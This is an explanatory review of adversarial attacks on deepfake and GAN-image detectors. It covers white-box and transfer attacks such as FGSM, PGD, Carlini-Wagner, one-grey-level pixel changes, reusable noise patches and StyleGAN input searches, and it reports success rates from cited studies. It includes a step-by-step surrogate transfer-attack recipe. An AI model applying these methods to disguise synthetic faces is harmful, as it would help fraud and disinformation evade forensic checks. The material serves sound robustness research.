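### Why FGSM did not reach zero on ResNet

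ResNet still detected 7.5% of the fakes, or 94 images, after FGSM attacks with full access to the model. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on every fake, so those 94 could be disguised too. But that attack has no ε to limit the change to each pixel, so its success does not prove that a change of 5 grey levels would have been enough for all 94.

FGSM most likely fell short because it takes only one step and never updates its gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using an object classifier with 1,000 classes and a normal accuracy of 78%. A single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability reduced accuracy to between 27% and 31%, whether the budget was 2 or 16 grey levels. Repeated steps of one grey level reduced it to 23% at a budget of 2 and to 0.7% at 16.

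Repetition helped much less when the attack only pushed away from the correct class. That attack still left 26% at the largest budget. This complication does not arise for a detector with only two classes.

Later tests on deepfake detectors found larger shortfalls than the one on ResNet. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors trained on face swaps and re-enactments, with a budget of 9 grey levels. With full access, FGSM succeeded on 71.7% of the images and four-step PGD succeeded on 99.6%.

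VGG is the more surprising case, since a single step fooled it every time. Its logit may be closer to linear over 5 grey levels than ResNet's, or its scores for fakes may lie closer to the threshold relative to the gradient. Gandhi and Jain did not measure either. They also attacked a second version of ResNet, trained for longer and partly on blurred images for one of the two defences they tested. This version still detected 2.2% of the fakes after white-box FGSM, so the attack again fell short of complete success, but by a smaller margin.

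### Why the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred poorly to VGG

In the black-box setting, the Carlini-Wagner attack did worse than FGSM against VGG, even though it is slower and more thorough. VGG still detected 26.6% of the fakes after the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 8.9% after FGSM. Gandhi and Jain suspected that the Carlini-Wagner attack had overfitted to ResNet, the surrogate.

Overfitting here means a perturbation depends on details of the surrogate that other networks do not share. FGSM uses the gradient once, so it follows only the general direction towards "real". An attack that runs for hundreds of steps adjusts the pixels to the surrogate's gradient at each step, and many of those adjustments may be useless against another detector.

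The idea came from work on object classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the success rate of iterative FGSM against black-box models gradually declined as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, proposed a different explanation, that repeated attacks often make smaller changes. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε. Repeated attacks commonly use just enough steps for a pixel to reach that limit if every step goes in the same direction, so the pixel falls short if some steps go back. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the step size and the number of steps separately, on 1,000 photographs with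 ε set to 16 grey levels. With the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer, and with enough steps the repeated attack transferred better than FGSM.

Attacks also transferred more often as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation increased. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out that size cannot be the only factor. If it were, the repeated attack would never have overtaken FGSM, which already uses the whole perturbation budget.

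The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to keep the ℓ2 size of its perturbations small, so those it computed on ResNet may have been weaker than those from FGSM. That could explain the result on VGG, but Gandhi and Jain did not report how large the perturbations were, so their results don't distinguish this explanation from overfitting.

Overfitting also does not easily explain the results in the opposite direction, from VGG to ResNet. Perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack computed on VGG fooled ResNet 95% of the time, compared with 78% for FGSM. The second version of ResNet gave nearly the same result, detecting 3.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 17.0% of the FGSM images. If long optimisation generally harmed transfer, it should have done so here too, so the explanation would have to be specific to ResNet as a surrogate.

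One possible explanation, also untested, is a difference in the scale of the logits. The attack measures κ in the surrogate's logits, whose scale can vary greatly between networks. In Carlini and Wagner's digit classifiers, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average after ordinary training and 482 after defensive distillation. A margin of 200 would be enormous for the first network but ordinary for the second. If ResNet's logits were on a larger scale than VGG's, the same κ would have been easier to reach on ResNet, and perturbations computed on it would have transferred less well.

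A close repeat of the experiment did not reproduce the irregularity. Shahriyar and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness of Sequence-based Deepfake Detector Models by Adversarial Perturbation*, used the same two attacks, the same κ and the same exchange of surrogates. Their fakes were videos of face swaps and re-enactments, and their two detectors, Conv-LSTM and FacenetLSTM, combine information from successive frames. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred much better than FGSM in both directions:

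| Detector under attack | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | Carlini-Wagner, black-box | Carlini-Wagner, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM | 21.7% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 99.7% |
| FacenetLSTM | 33.9% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 98.8% |

These figures are the share of attacked frames that the detector labelled real. Shahriyar and Wright also reported the largest change to any pixel value, which averaged about 0.06 for both attacks. This is weak evidence that the size of the change did not cause the difference, because FGSM cannot change a pixel by more than its ε, which they give as 0.03. In Serrano and colleagues, too, the stronger attack transferred better, with PGD succeeding on 89.8% of images without access to the target and FGSM on 56.5%. The poor transfer from ResNet to VGG looks more like a peculiarity of that pair, or of the attack's settings, than a general weakness of multi-step attacks.

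### How much the black-box attacker knew

Gandhi and Jain gave their attacker the training data and withheld only the target's architecture and weights. The surrogate and the target therefore learned to tell the same CelebA photographs from the same fakes, all made by one GAN, and may well have come to rely on many of the same traces. A perturbation that hides those traces from one detector would then tend to hide them from the other.

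They also argued that having the true labels of the training images is almost the same as knowing how the target labels them, because both detectors classified over 94% of those images correctly. The attacker could therefore have known nearly all of the target's labels for 7,500 images without querying it. Someone attacking a commercial detector would normally have neither the training images nor the detector's labels for them.

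Serrano and colleagues call this situation "cross-model", meaning that the attacker has the same dataset as the defender but a different architecture. In their cross-model tests, the success rate fell by about 10 points for PGD and 15 for FGSM, close to the average of 14 in Gandhi and Jain. Their "cross-dataset" tests changed only the images under attack. The surrogate and the target were still trained on the same data, so these tests do not show what happens when an attacker has to train a surrogate on different data.

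Shared training data does not guarantee a small drop in success. The two detectors in Shahriyar and Wright were also trained on the same videos, yet the success rate fell by between 33 and 47 points when perturbations made for one were used on the other. A small drop is also possible without shared data. In Carlini and Wagner, two digit classifiers were trained on separate halves of a dataset, and nearly every perturbation transferred between them at a high κ. However, classifying digits is a much simpler task than detecting fake faces, and both halves came from the same collection.

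The high κ probably also helped the black-box attacker, because it pushes images well past the surrogate's threshold. Gandhi and Jain chose a κ of 200 partly because of how much it lowered the attacked detector's accuracy. FGSM has no such setting but still succeeded 78% and 91% of the time, so a high κ cannot explain all of the transfer.

With only two detectors, we can't tell how typical the pair was. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors and found average success rates of 7% and 20% for their two attacks when the perturbation came from a single surrogate. The rates were higher when the surrogate and the target had the same training data. The drop in the two-detector test, from nearly 100% to between 73% and 95%, is mild by comparison.

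## Why do attackers with full access almost always succeed?

An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate how to change every pixel, test the result, and repeat this until the detector's verdict changes. Detectors of generated images are also sensitive to extremely small changes, so the attacked image usually looks the same as the original. In the most detailed study, by Carlini and Farid, each of four white-box attacks got most fakes past the Wang detector. Mamede and colleagues later measured average white-box success rates above 99% on 60 other detectors.

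### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Farid used the 94,036 images that Wang and colleagues had released, on which the detector's AUC was 0.97. The AUC stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring, which are ordinary ways of disguising an image's origin. For the attacks, they randomly picked 10,000 of the fakes, at 224×224 pixels.

The first attack minimized the size of the perturbation, measured by ℓ2 distance. The detector's threshold was set so that 5% of real images were falsely flagged as fake. The detector caught only 50% of the fakes at a distance of 0.02, and 0.1% at a distance of 0.1. Random guessing with the same false-alarm rate would catch 5% of fakes, so the detector was still useful at 0.02 but far worse than guessing at 0.1. The paper incorrectly describes the 50% result as chance performance.

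### Why saving the image can undo the attack

These perturbations exist only while the image is in memory as decimal numbers. An ℓ2 distance of 0.1 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each value by 0.1 ÷ √150,528 = 0.00026, or 0.07 of a grey level. Saving the image as a PNG rounds this change away and restores the original fake.

An uneven perturbation would not survive rounding much better. With a total distance of 0.1, at most 2,601 values (1.7%) can change by the half level needed to survive, and only if no other value changes.

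Rounding can also make an attack fail when part of the perturbation survives. An attack that minimises the change to an image leaves it barely past the threshold, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes pushes such images back to the correct side.

In their earlier work on object and digit classifiers, Carlini and Wagner rounded the attacked image. If rounding spoiled the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again. This repair never failed, and they counted only attacks that still worked after rounding.

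Carlini and Farid instead used their ℓ0 attack, which changes pixels by one grey level, enough for the change to be stored. They called this flipping a pixel's lowest-order bit, the last binary digit of its stored value. Changing 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes past the detector, changing 2% got 71.3% past, and changing 4% got 89.7% past. Nearly all the fakes passed when just under 11% of the pixels were changed.

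An attack needs a larger total change to survive rounding when the image is saved. Moving all three colour values by one level in 1% of the pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.15, which is still practically invisible. Before rounding, a distance of 0.02 was enough to make the detector miss half the fakes.

### The Frank detector and the reverse attack

Carlini and Farid had already developed this attack when Frank and colleagues released their detector, so they adapted it to that detector too. Because the detector also identifies which GAN produced a fake, they counted an attack as a success only if the detector classified the image as real. Changing half of the pixels by one level reduced the share of ProGAN images detected from 99% to 0%. That is many more pixels than the attack on the Wang detector required, but Carlini and Farid did not report whether fewer would have been enough.

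Making the Wang detector label a real photograph as fake was harder than making it label a fake as real. Succeeding on half the photographs required changing just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for half the fakes. Carlini and Farid found this somewhat surprising and did not explain it. Photographs could typically score farther from the threshold than fakes do, or the score could change less steeply around them.

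### Pushing fakes below the photographs

The ℓ0 attack stops once a fake's score falls below the threshold. Since only 5% of real photographs score above that threshold, a fake just under it still scores higher than about 95% of them. If every fake ended up just under the threshold, the success rate would be 100% and the AUC would still be about 0.95.

Carlini and Farid's second attack lowers the fake-score as far as it can within a fixed limit on changes to the image. When it could change 40% of the pixels by one grey level, the AUC, which is the share of fake-photograph pairs in which the fake scores higher, fell from 0.966 to 0.27. When it could change all of them, the AUC fell to 0.0005, or one pair in 2,000. Because the AUC depends on how fakes rank against photographs, it can stay well above zero when 40% of the pixels are changed, even though changing 11% can fool the detector on nearly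 every fake.

### One change for every fake

Both of these attacks need a new calculation for each image. Carlini and Farid also designed an attack that can be computed once and reused. It pastes a 24×24-pixel square of coloured noise over a corner of any fake. They made the square by repeatedly picking one of 5,000 training images, adding the square, and adjusting the square's pixels to lower the fake-score. On the 10,000 test images, which they had not used in this process, the square reduced the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085.

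The square covers about 1% of the image and is plainly visible, since the attack limits its area but not its contrast. The rest of the fake is unchanged and still contains the usual traces of GAN generation, but the square produces enough evidence for "real" to outweigh them.

For their fourth attack, Carlini and Farid changed the generator's input instead of editing the finished image. They described StyleGAN as taking two inputs, one for high-level attributes such as pose and hair length and another for low-level ones such as freckles. They searched for a single low-level input that would make the detector classify the image as real whatever the high-level input was. At each step, they drew a new high-level input at random, generated the image, and adjusted the low-level input. The resulting images were as photorealistic as ordinary StyleGAN output and nearly indistinguishable from the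 originals. The detector's AUC on StyleGAN images fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

The last column of the table uses the AUC to work out the smallest share of fakes that could have passed if 5% of photographs caused a false alarm:

| Attack on the Wang detector | AUC before | AUC after | Fakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey level, 40% of pixels | 0.966 | 0.27 | at least 72% |
| One grey level, all pixels | 0.966 | 0.0005 | at least 99.9% |
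| Reusable 24×24 square | 0.966 | 0.085 | at least 91% |
| Reusable StyleGAN input | 0.99 | 0.17 | at least 82% |

The reusable attacks are somewhat weaker, as expected when a single change has to work on thousands of images, but the attacker needs access to the detector only once. The same study's attack without any access lowered the detector's AUC to 0.22, making it almost as effective as the reusable StyleGAN input.

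### Searching StyleGAN for faces that pass

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to one face at a time in *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*. Their attack searches the "manifold", the set of all faces that StyleGAN can produce, for a face that looks like the original but that the detector labels real.

The search resembles PGD but changes StyleGAN's inputs rather than an image's pixels. The attacker generates a face, runs the detector on it, and backpropagates through the detector and then StyleGAN to find how each input affects the detector's loss. The attacker then moves every input by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. This requires the weights of both networks.

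Li and colleagues changed either the latent vector or the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer, or both. They changed each number in the latent vector by 0.004 per step for at most ten steps, or at most 0.04 in total. These changes were small, since most of the numbers lie between −2 and 2.

They tested this on two detectors built from standard image classifiers, EfficientNet-B3 and Xception. The training set was 50,000 FFHQ portraits and 50,000 StyleGAN faces, so these results, unlike most of Carlini and Farid's, are specifically about wholly synthetic faces. The table gives the share of 5,000 new fakes that each detector still caught, along with results for attacks that edit the finished image:

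| White-box attack | EfficientNet-B3 | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| FGSM | 13% | 5% |
| PGD with an ℓ∞ budget | 0% | 5% |
| PGD with an ℓ2 budget | 60% | 63% |
| Search of StyleGAN's inputs | 0% | 0% |

The detection rate was 0% whether the attack changed the latent vector, the noise or both. Most faces passed as real after one or two steps. When the attack combined the losses of the two detectors, EfficientNet detected 0.5% of the resulting faces and Xception detected none.

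These faces are unmodified StyleGAN output. Both detectors had learned to recognize whatever traces the generator normally leaves, but only in a form that a slightly different input could avoid.

The StyleGAN search doesn't limit how much it can change an image, and the pixel changes are large. The mean squared error between original and attacked faces was 0.009, equivalent to about 24 grey levels per pixel value. But people judge these changes differently from added noise. Li and colleagues showed 100 users 100 sets of attacked images and asked which image in each set most resembled the original. In all 10,000 answers, users chose the image from the StyleGAN search over those from FGSM and PGD, even though the FGSM images were closer to the originals pixel by pixel.

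That comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixel attacks. Li and colleagues gave them an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, although budgets of 8 are common and Carlini and Farid needed only 1. The FGSM images also had a mean squared error of 0.004, which corresponds to about 16 levels per value and is hard to reconcile with a budget of 77.

The attacker also has to stop the search early to keep the person the same. After three to five steps of adjusting the noise, some faces had visibly changed, and changes to the coarse layers could alter the hair, beard or apparent gender.

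The faces fooled other detectors less often than images from the ℓ∞ pixel attacks did. Faces computed on EfficientNet reduced Xception's detection rate from 93% to 50%, but EfficientNet still detected 90% of those computed on Xception. Li and colleagues suggested that the faces still contain StyleGAN traces that a different detector can find, and that the search overfits to the detector it uses.

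Later work extended the search to forged faces that StyleGAN did not make. The attack in *Counterfactual Explanations for Face Forgery Detection via Adversarial Removal of Artifacts* (2024) first converts the forged picture into StyleGAN inputs, then changes only those that affect the traces of forgery, to preserve the rest of the face. The paper reports that this attack transfers between detectors better than ordinary pixel attacks do.

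### Why so little is enough

White-box attacks almost always succeed partly because an attacker who can run the detector knows at once whether an attempt has failed, and can then take more steps or allow a larger change. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the perturbation had to be, and their attacks never failed on any of their three datasets. When the perturbation has no size limit, its size is a better measure of the detector's robustness than the success rate is.

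A detector's many inputs also help the attacker, because tiny changes to each one add up when they all follow the gradient. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients also became much steeper as training gained the last few points of accuracy. Training that continued after the loss had stopped improving sometimes raised accuracy further, but made the network much easier to attack. A detector tuned for the highest possible accuracy may have become easier to attack in the same way.

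Having only two classes makes the attacker's aim simple. The only wrong label for a fake face is "real", so anything that lowers the evidence for "fake" raises the evidence for "real". With more classes, the attack is harder if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. On an object classifier with 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner had to change images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32 to get any wrong label, 0.96 to get one chosen at random, and 2.22 to get the least likely one.

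But the perturbations cannot be this small just because the detector has only two classes. An attacker who will accept any wrong label from an object classifier has 999 to choose from, yet still has to change the image more than the Wang detector requires. Carlini and Farid wrote in one place that an object classifier with the same architecture and image size needs an ℓ2 distance over 16 times larger than 0.02, and in another that the difference is roughly 10 times.

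The first figure seems to come from Carlini and Wagner, whom they cite for it, since 0.32 is 16 times 0.02. However, Carlini and Wagner measured 0.32 on a different architecture, Inception v3, with 299×299-pixel images. The 0.32 is also an average distance, while 0.02 is the distance at which half the fakes pass. These differences make the comparison rough, but they can't easily explain a gap of around ten times.

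A more likely reason is that the detector relies on very faint evidence. A classifier that tells dogs from cars can use large shapes with strong contrast. A convincing fake face has the same large shapes as a photograph, so training makes the detector sensitive to slight regularities in texture, which a slight change can hide or imitate. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one grey level, because image files discard them. The Wang detector gave a different classification after changes of a few hundredths of a level.

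Li and colleagues found some support for this by changing the noise at one StyleGAN layer at a time. When they changed any of the three coarsest of the eight layers, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the fakes. At the fifth layer, detection fell to 35% for EfficientNet and 23% for Xception, and at each of the three finest layers it was 1% or less. Both detectors evidently depended on fine detail. But the finer layers also have more noise values for the attacker to adjust, so the faintness of the detail is probably not the whole reason.

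### A suspected trace of JPEG compression

Carlini and Farid wanted to know what the Wang detector was reacting to, so they averaged the perturbations that fooled it on 2,000 StyleGAN images. The average was a highly regular pattern aligned with a grid of 8×8-pixel blocks. JPEG compression divides images into blocks of this size and simplifies each separately, which can leave faint edges between them. Carlini and Farid suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training data contained traces of JPEG compression.

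If the photographs had been through JPEG compression and the fakes had not, a detector could score well by treating signs of compression as evidence of a photograph. To make a fake pass, the attacker would then only need to add a faint imitation of the grid pattern that JPEG compression leaves.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, listed most of the real images in the Wang detector's training data as JPEGs later saved as PNG files, and the fakes as PNGs from the start. To test what a detector learns from data with this flaw, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, retrained the Wang detector without the random blurring and compression used in its original training. It correctly classified 83.3% of a set of 1,500 photographs and 1,500 StyleGAN images. When they compressed only the fakes, at a mild quality setting of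 90, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

This result alone does not prove that the detector relies on compression, because compressing a fake may also destroy traces of the generator. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this problem by compressing real photographs, which contain no such traces. Their detector used the Wang architecture but was trained on images from the generator Midjourney. It classified 80.5% of uncompressed FFHQ portraits as real, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, which shows that it used compression as evidence that an image was a photograph.

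The evidence that JPEG compression causes the extreme sensitivity is weaker for the original Wang detector, where compression is a plausible cause but not an established one. Wang and colleagues compressed some of their training images at random, which should have made compression a less reliable clue. The generator, ProGAN, could also produce a grid of 8×8 pixels, because it repeatedly doubles the image size and three doublings turn one pixel into an 8×8 block.

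Removing this flaw would not make a detector safe either. The FFHQ portraits are uncompressed PNG files, so the detectors in Li and colleagues probably had much less of a compression difference to learn from, but the StyleGAN search still fooled them every time. They may have been less sensitive to pixel changes, though. They still caught about 60% of the fakes under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, while a third of that distance defeated the Wang detector almost completely. The networks, image sizes and attacks all differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

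### When full access is not enough

ℓ2 PGD had perfect gradients in that experiment and failed mainly because its budget was too small. Li and colleagues set the limit to 0.3 for both versions of PGD, but this allows much larger changes under ℓ∞, where every pixel value may move by 77 grey levels. Under ℓ2, a perturbation spread evenly over a 300×300 image can move each value by only about 0.15 of a level. A small budget also limited attacks on the Wang detector, which still caught half the fakes at a distance of 0.02.

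Single-step attacks can fail even when large perturbations are allowed, because they compute the gradient only once. In Li and colleagues' experiments, EfficientNet still detected 13% of the fakes after FGSM, but none after ℓ∞ PGD with the same perturbation limit.

Misleading gradients are a different problem, because more steps do not help if the gradient gives no useful direction. The clearest example is defensive distillation, the training method that made some gradients round to zero. In the original tests on handwritten digits, stronger distillation reduced an existing attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks through the logits and succeeded every time. The average change they needed to make to the digits rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 in ℓ2 distance, so distillation had hidden the vulnerability without removing much of it.

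Some other defences interfere with gradients differently, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed to later work that got past the leading ones by replacing the unusable gradients with approximations. A low white-box success rate may therefore mean only that the attack used the wrong gradient. To tell whether a detector is robust, researchers have to try attacks designed for it.

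## How can a detector be fooled by someone who has no access to it?

An attacker without access to a detector can train a similar one, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. Images that fool the surrogate often fool the original detector too.

The alternative is a query attack, but that requires answers from the target. Neekhara (2021) noted in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* that earlier query attacks on deepfake videos took many queries and needed the detector's score for every frame.

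### Training a substitute and attacking it

A transfer attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects photographs and GAN images and trains a surrogate to tell them apart.
2. The attacker runs a white-box attack, such as PGD, until the surrogate labels the fakes real.
3. The attacker submits those same images to the target, with no further changes.

Only the last step involves the target detector. The attacker does not need to see the detector's output, but without it the attacker cannot tell which images failed or correct them.

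Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow described this procedure in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) and measured how well it works on handwritten digits. They trained five neural networks, each on its own set of 10,000 images, with no overlap between the sets. At least 49% of the images perturbed to fool one network also fooled each of the others. However, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 77 grey levels, which would be obvious on a face.

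An attacker who has no labelled images can use the target's outputs as labels. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate model on 800 such labels. Images altered to fool the surrogate also fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time.

### Why a perturbation made for one detector works on another

The usual explanation is that classifiers trained on the same problem learn similar decision boundaries. A detector's decision boundary separates the images it labels fake from those it labels real. If two detectors have nearly the same boundary, a change that moves an image across one boundary will often move it across the other.

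In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph by varying amounts, both along the gradient of the object classifier VGG-16 and in a random direction. They then plotted where VGG-16 and four other classifiers stopped labelling it correctly. For this photograph, the five boundaries nearly coincided, and they lay closer to the original along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction. An attacker following that gradient would therefore soon have fooled the other four classifiers as well.

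Attacks transferred between networks even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that attacks transfer because the perturbations align with a model's weights, but Liu and colleagues found that this explanation did not hold for the larger networks they tested.

The toy detector from earlier, whose weights are all the same size, shows how a perturbation can transfer even when the surrogate's and target's gradients are almost perpendicular. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 55% of the inputs and the opposite sign for 45%. The two gradients are then 84 degrees apart. A step of one grey level lowers the target's logit by 5.9 if it is computed on the target itself, and by 0.59 if it is computed on the surrogate. To change the verdict, the attacker has to move every input by 6.8 grey levels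 using the surrogate, compared with 0.68 using the target and typically 263 using random noise.

The object classifiers showed a similar trade-off. Perturbations averaging less than 2 grey levels fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly. When the average change was about 23 levels, between 61% and 95% of the images also fooled another network. When Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations on four networks at once, at least 94% of the images fooled the fifth, with an average change of about 17 levels.

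Their plot also suggests why the smallest perturbations fail. The region that VGG-16 labelled correctly had a small hole where it gave a wrong label. The other networks had no such hole, so an image that lands there fools only VGG-16.

### Carlini and Farid's attack on the Wang detector

Carlini and Farid built their surrogate from ResNet-18, a smaller version of the Wang detector's network. They trained it from scratch on ProGAN images and the photographs used to train ProGAN. (The paper gives the training set size as one million images in one place and two million in another.) Their training was simpler than the Wang detector's and produced a worse detector, with an AUC of 0.85 and about three times as many errors.

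They then ran their ℓ0 attack on the surrogate, which lowered its AUC from 0.85 to 0.003. The same images lowered the Wang detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. The fakes came from StyleGAN, which neither detector had seen in training.

The attack must have pushed the fakes well past the surrogate's threshold, because fakes left just below it would have kept the AUC high. The paper does not explain how an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible pushed them so far, but the extra distance probably helped them transfer to the other detector.

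A mediocre surrogate was good enough because the attacker already knows which images are fake and needs only the surrogate's gradient, not its classifications. With an AUC of 0.85, the surrogate had clearly learned some traces that distinguish GAN images from photographs, and hiding those traces also affected the better detector.

The Wang detector's extreme sensitivity also left plenty of room for error. The ℓ0 attack can change each value by at most one grey level. Changing every value by that much gives an ℓ2 distance 76 times as large as the one an attacker with full access needed to get half the fakes past the detector. If the detector's score changes roughly linearly, a perturbation of that size could point almost entirely in the wrong direction and still succeed. Carlini and Farid did not report how many pixels they changed in the transferred images, so the actual margin may have been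 smaller.

Carlini and Farid let the attacker know the type of detector in use, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. In practice, the attacker also had a surrogate from the same family of networks as the target, trained on the output of the same generator. A website that keeps its detector private might not reveal the network family or the generator. They called this attack the weakest of those they tried and the most realistic.

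### Earlier evidence that forensic attacks do not transfer

Two years earlier, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, had concluded that such attacks generally fail. They tested detectors of two ordinary edits, resizing and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Like GAN detectors, these look for faint statistical traces. The surrogate differed from the target in its training photographs, its architecture or both. One of the two attacks was a repeated form of FGSM, and the other, called JSMA, makes large changes to a few pixels:

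| Attack | Average largest change to a pixel | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM, weak | about 0.3 grey levels | 100% | 0–18% in eight tests |
| Repeated FGSM, strong | about 2.5 grey levels | 100% | 69–94% in five tests, under 1% in three |
| JSMA | 14–71 grey levels | 98–100% | 78% in one test, 0–11% in fifteen |

The strong version of FGSM transferred well in most cases, and its three failures all involved resizing. Barni and colleagues treated its successes as exceptions, partly because the attack left visible marks in smooth parts of the image.

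Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found even less transfer between detectors that were almost identical. They trained each of six architectures three times on the same edited and unedited images. One version only separated edited images from unedited ones, another also named the type of edit, and the third named both the type and its exact settings. Repeated FGSM averaged between 87% and 98% success on the version it was computed on. It never succeeded on the other versions in any of 36 tests, which is odd because one would expect detectors to miss a few edited images even without an attack. A second attack, which used a trained network to disguise the edits, averaged at most 26% on the other versions.

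In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the failure to transfer to the attack software. Popular packages search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate detector, so they leave the image just past its decision boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly different, the target may still detect the image as fake.

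To fix this, they continued the attack until the surrogate's logit for "unaltered" exceeded its logit for "altered" by a chosen margin. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a parameter, κ, for this margin, but a standard implementation did not always reach the κ they set, so they made the margin a condition for stopping. When the surrogate and the target detector had different architectures, the success rate rose from 0–27% to 84–97% against detectors of median filtering, and from at most 2% to 52–84% against detectors of resizing.

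The larger margin required larger perturbations. In one pair of median-filter detectors, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate rose from 8% to 91% as the typical change grew from about 0.09 to 1 grey level. The resizing detectors required changes of about 8 levels. The earlier attacks therefore failed largely because they were too weak, at least when the surrogate and the target are trained on the same photographs. Strong attacks are harder to hide on a GAN face because viewers easily notice noise on smooth skin.

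### Hiding the perturbation in the colours

In *Perception Matters* (2020), Wang, Ding and colleagues, a different group from the one that built the Wang detector, tried to make stronger perturbations less visible. They found that FGSM usually moves a pixel's red, green and blue values in the same direction, which mainly makes the pixel lighter or darker. People notice changes in brightness more easily than changes in colour.

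Their attack therefore converts the image to YCbCr, which stores brightness in one channel and colour in the other two. It takes ten steps along the gradient, with momentum, and limits the change to each channel separately. For StyleGAN faces, brightness could change by up to 2.5 levels and each colour channel by up to 6.

They tested it on wholly synthetic faces from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, using six neural networks and one older type of detector based on colour statistics. One network served as the surrogate and the other six detectors as targets. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the detection rate. Unlike the paper's own averages, the black-box averages in the table exclude the surrogate.

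| Faces | Attack | White-box | Black-box average | Black-box range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | FGSM | 98.6 | 69.0 | 20.6–97.6 |
| StyleGAN | Repeated FGSM with momentum | 98.6 | 72.2 | 21.1–98.6 |
| StyleGAN | Colour attack | 98.6 | 75.9 | 40.9–98.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | FGSM | 98.8 | 58.0 | 2.6–98.9 |
| StyleGAN2 | Repeated FGSM with momentum | 98.8 | 60.8 | 6.4–99.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | Colour attack | 98.8 | 69.3 | 12.9–99.0 |

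The colour attack transferred better on average, though not to every detector. Against the network with the Wang architecture, the momentum attack did better on both StyleGAN faces (81 points versus 63) and StyleGAN2 faces (23 versus 14). The colour attack had a clearer advantage in appearance, as volunteers who compared the attacked images judged its images the cleanest.

Wang, Ding and colleagues argued that Barni and colleagues found little transfer because they used conventional attacks. Their results only partly support this, since plain FGSM also transferred well, with changes of about 6 levels. The size of the perturbations probably mattered more than the choice of colour channels. The attacker also had a large advantage because the surrogate and all six targets were trained on the same images.

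Making photographs look fake was harder than making fakes look real, as Carlini and Farid had also found with full access to the detector. Even with somewhat larger limits, the colour attack lowered the unseen detectors' accuracy on photographs by only 43 points on average. On photographs, it had no effect on the detector based on colour statistics, although it had fooled that detector on nearly every fake.

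### A network that adds the traces of a photograph

Instead of computing a perturbation for each image, Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, trained a neural network to alter any fake it receives. Their aim was to add the traces that detectors associate with photographs, without visibly changing the picture. Training minimises

α × (average change per pixel) + (classification loss)

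where the classification loss is high when a detector still recognises the altered image as fake, and α sets how much image quality counts. Once trained, the network can process images of any size without a new search.

The white-box version takes its classification loss from the target, while the black-box version uses a weighted sum of the losses from several other detectors. These detectors use different criteria to recognize a photograph, so an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool a detector outside the group. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on several classifiers at once for the same reason.

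Zhao and Stamm trained eight detectors with different architectures on faces from StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and StarGAN-v2, a GAN that converts images from one style to another. They then compared their network with the standard attacks. These are the average success rates on faces:

| Attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.8% | 10.0% |
| FGSM | 51.5% | 8.9% |
| PGD | 92.9% | 6.5% |
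| Trained network | 93.7% | 75.1% |

The trained network's average success rate combines very different results for different detectors. The network fooled six of them on between 87% and 92% of images, but it fooled MISLNet, a network designed for image forensics, on only 40% and ResNet-50 on only 24%.

The comparison also favours the trained network because it learned from six or seven detectors together, while the standard attacks used one surrogate at a time. The table therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from the additional detectors rather than the network itself. The advantage was much smaller on pictures of objects, where the trained network succeeded on 70% of images without access to the detector and the standard attacks on roughly 45% to 60%.

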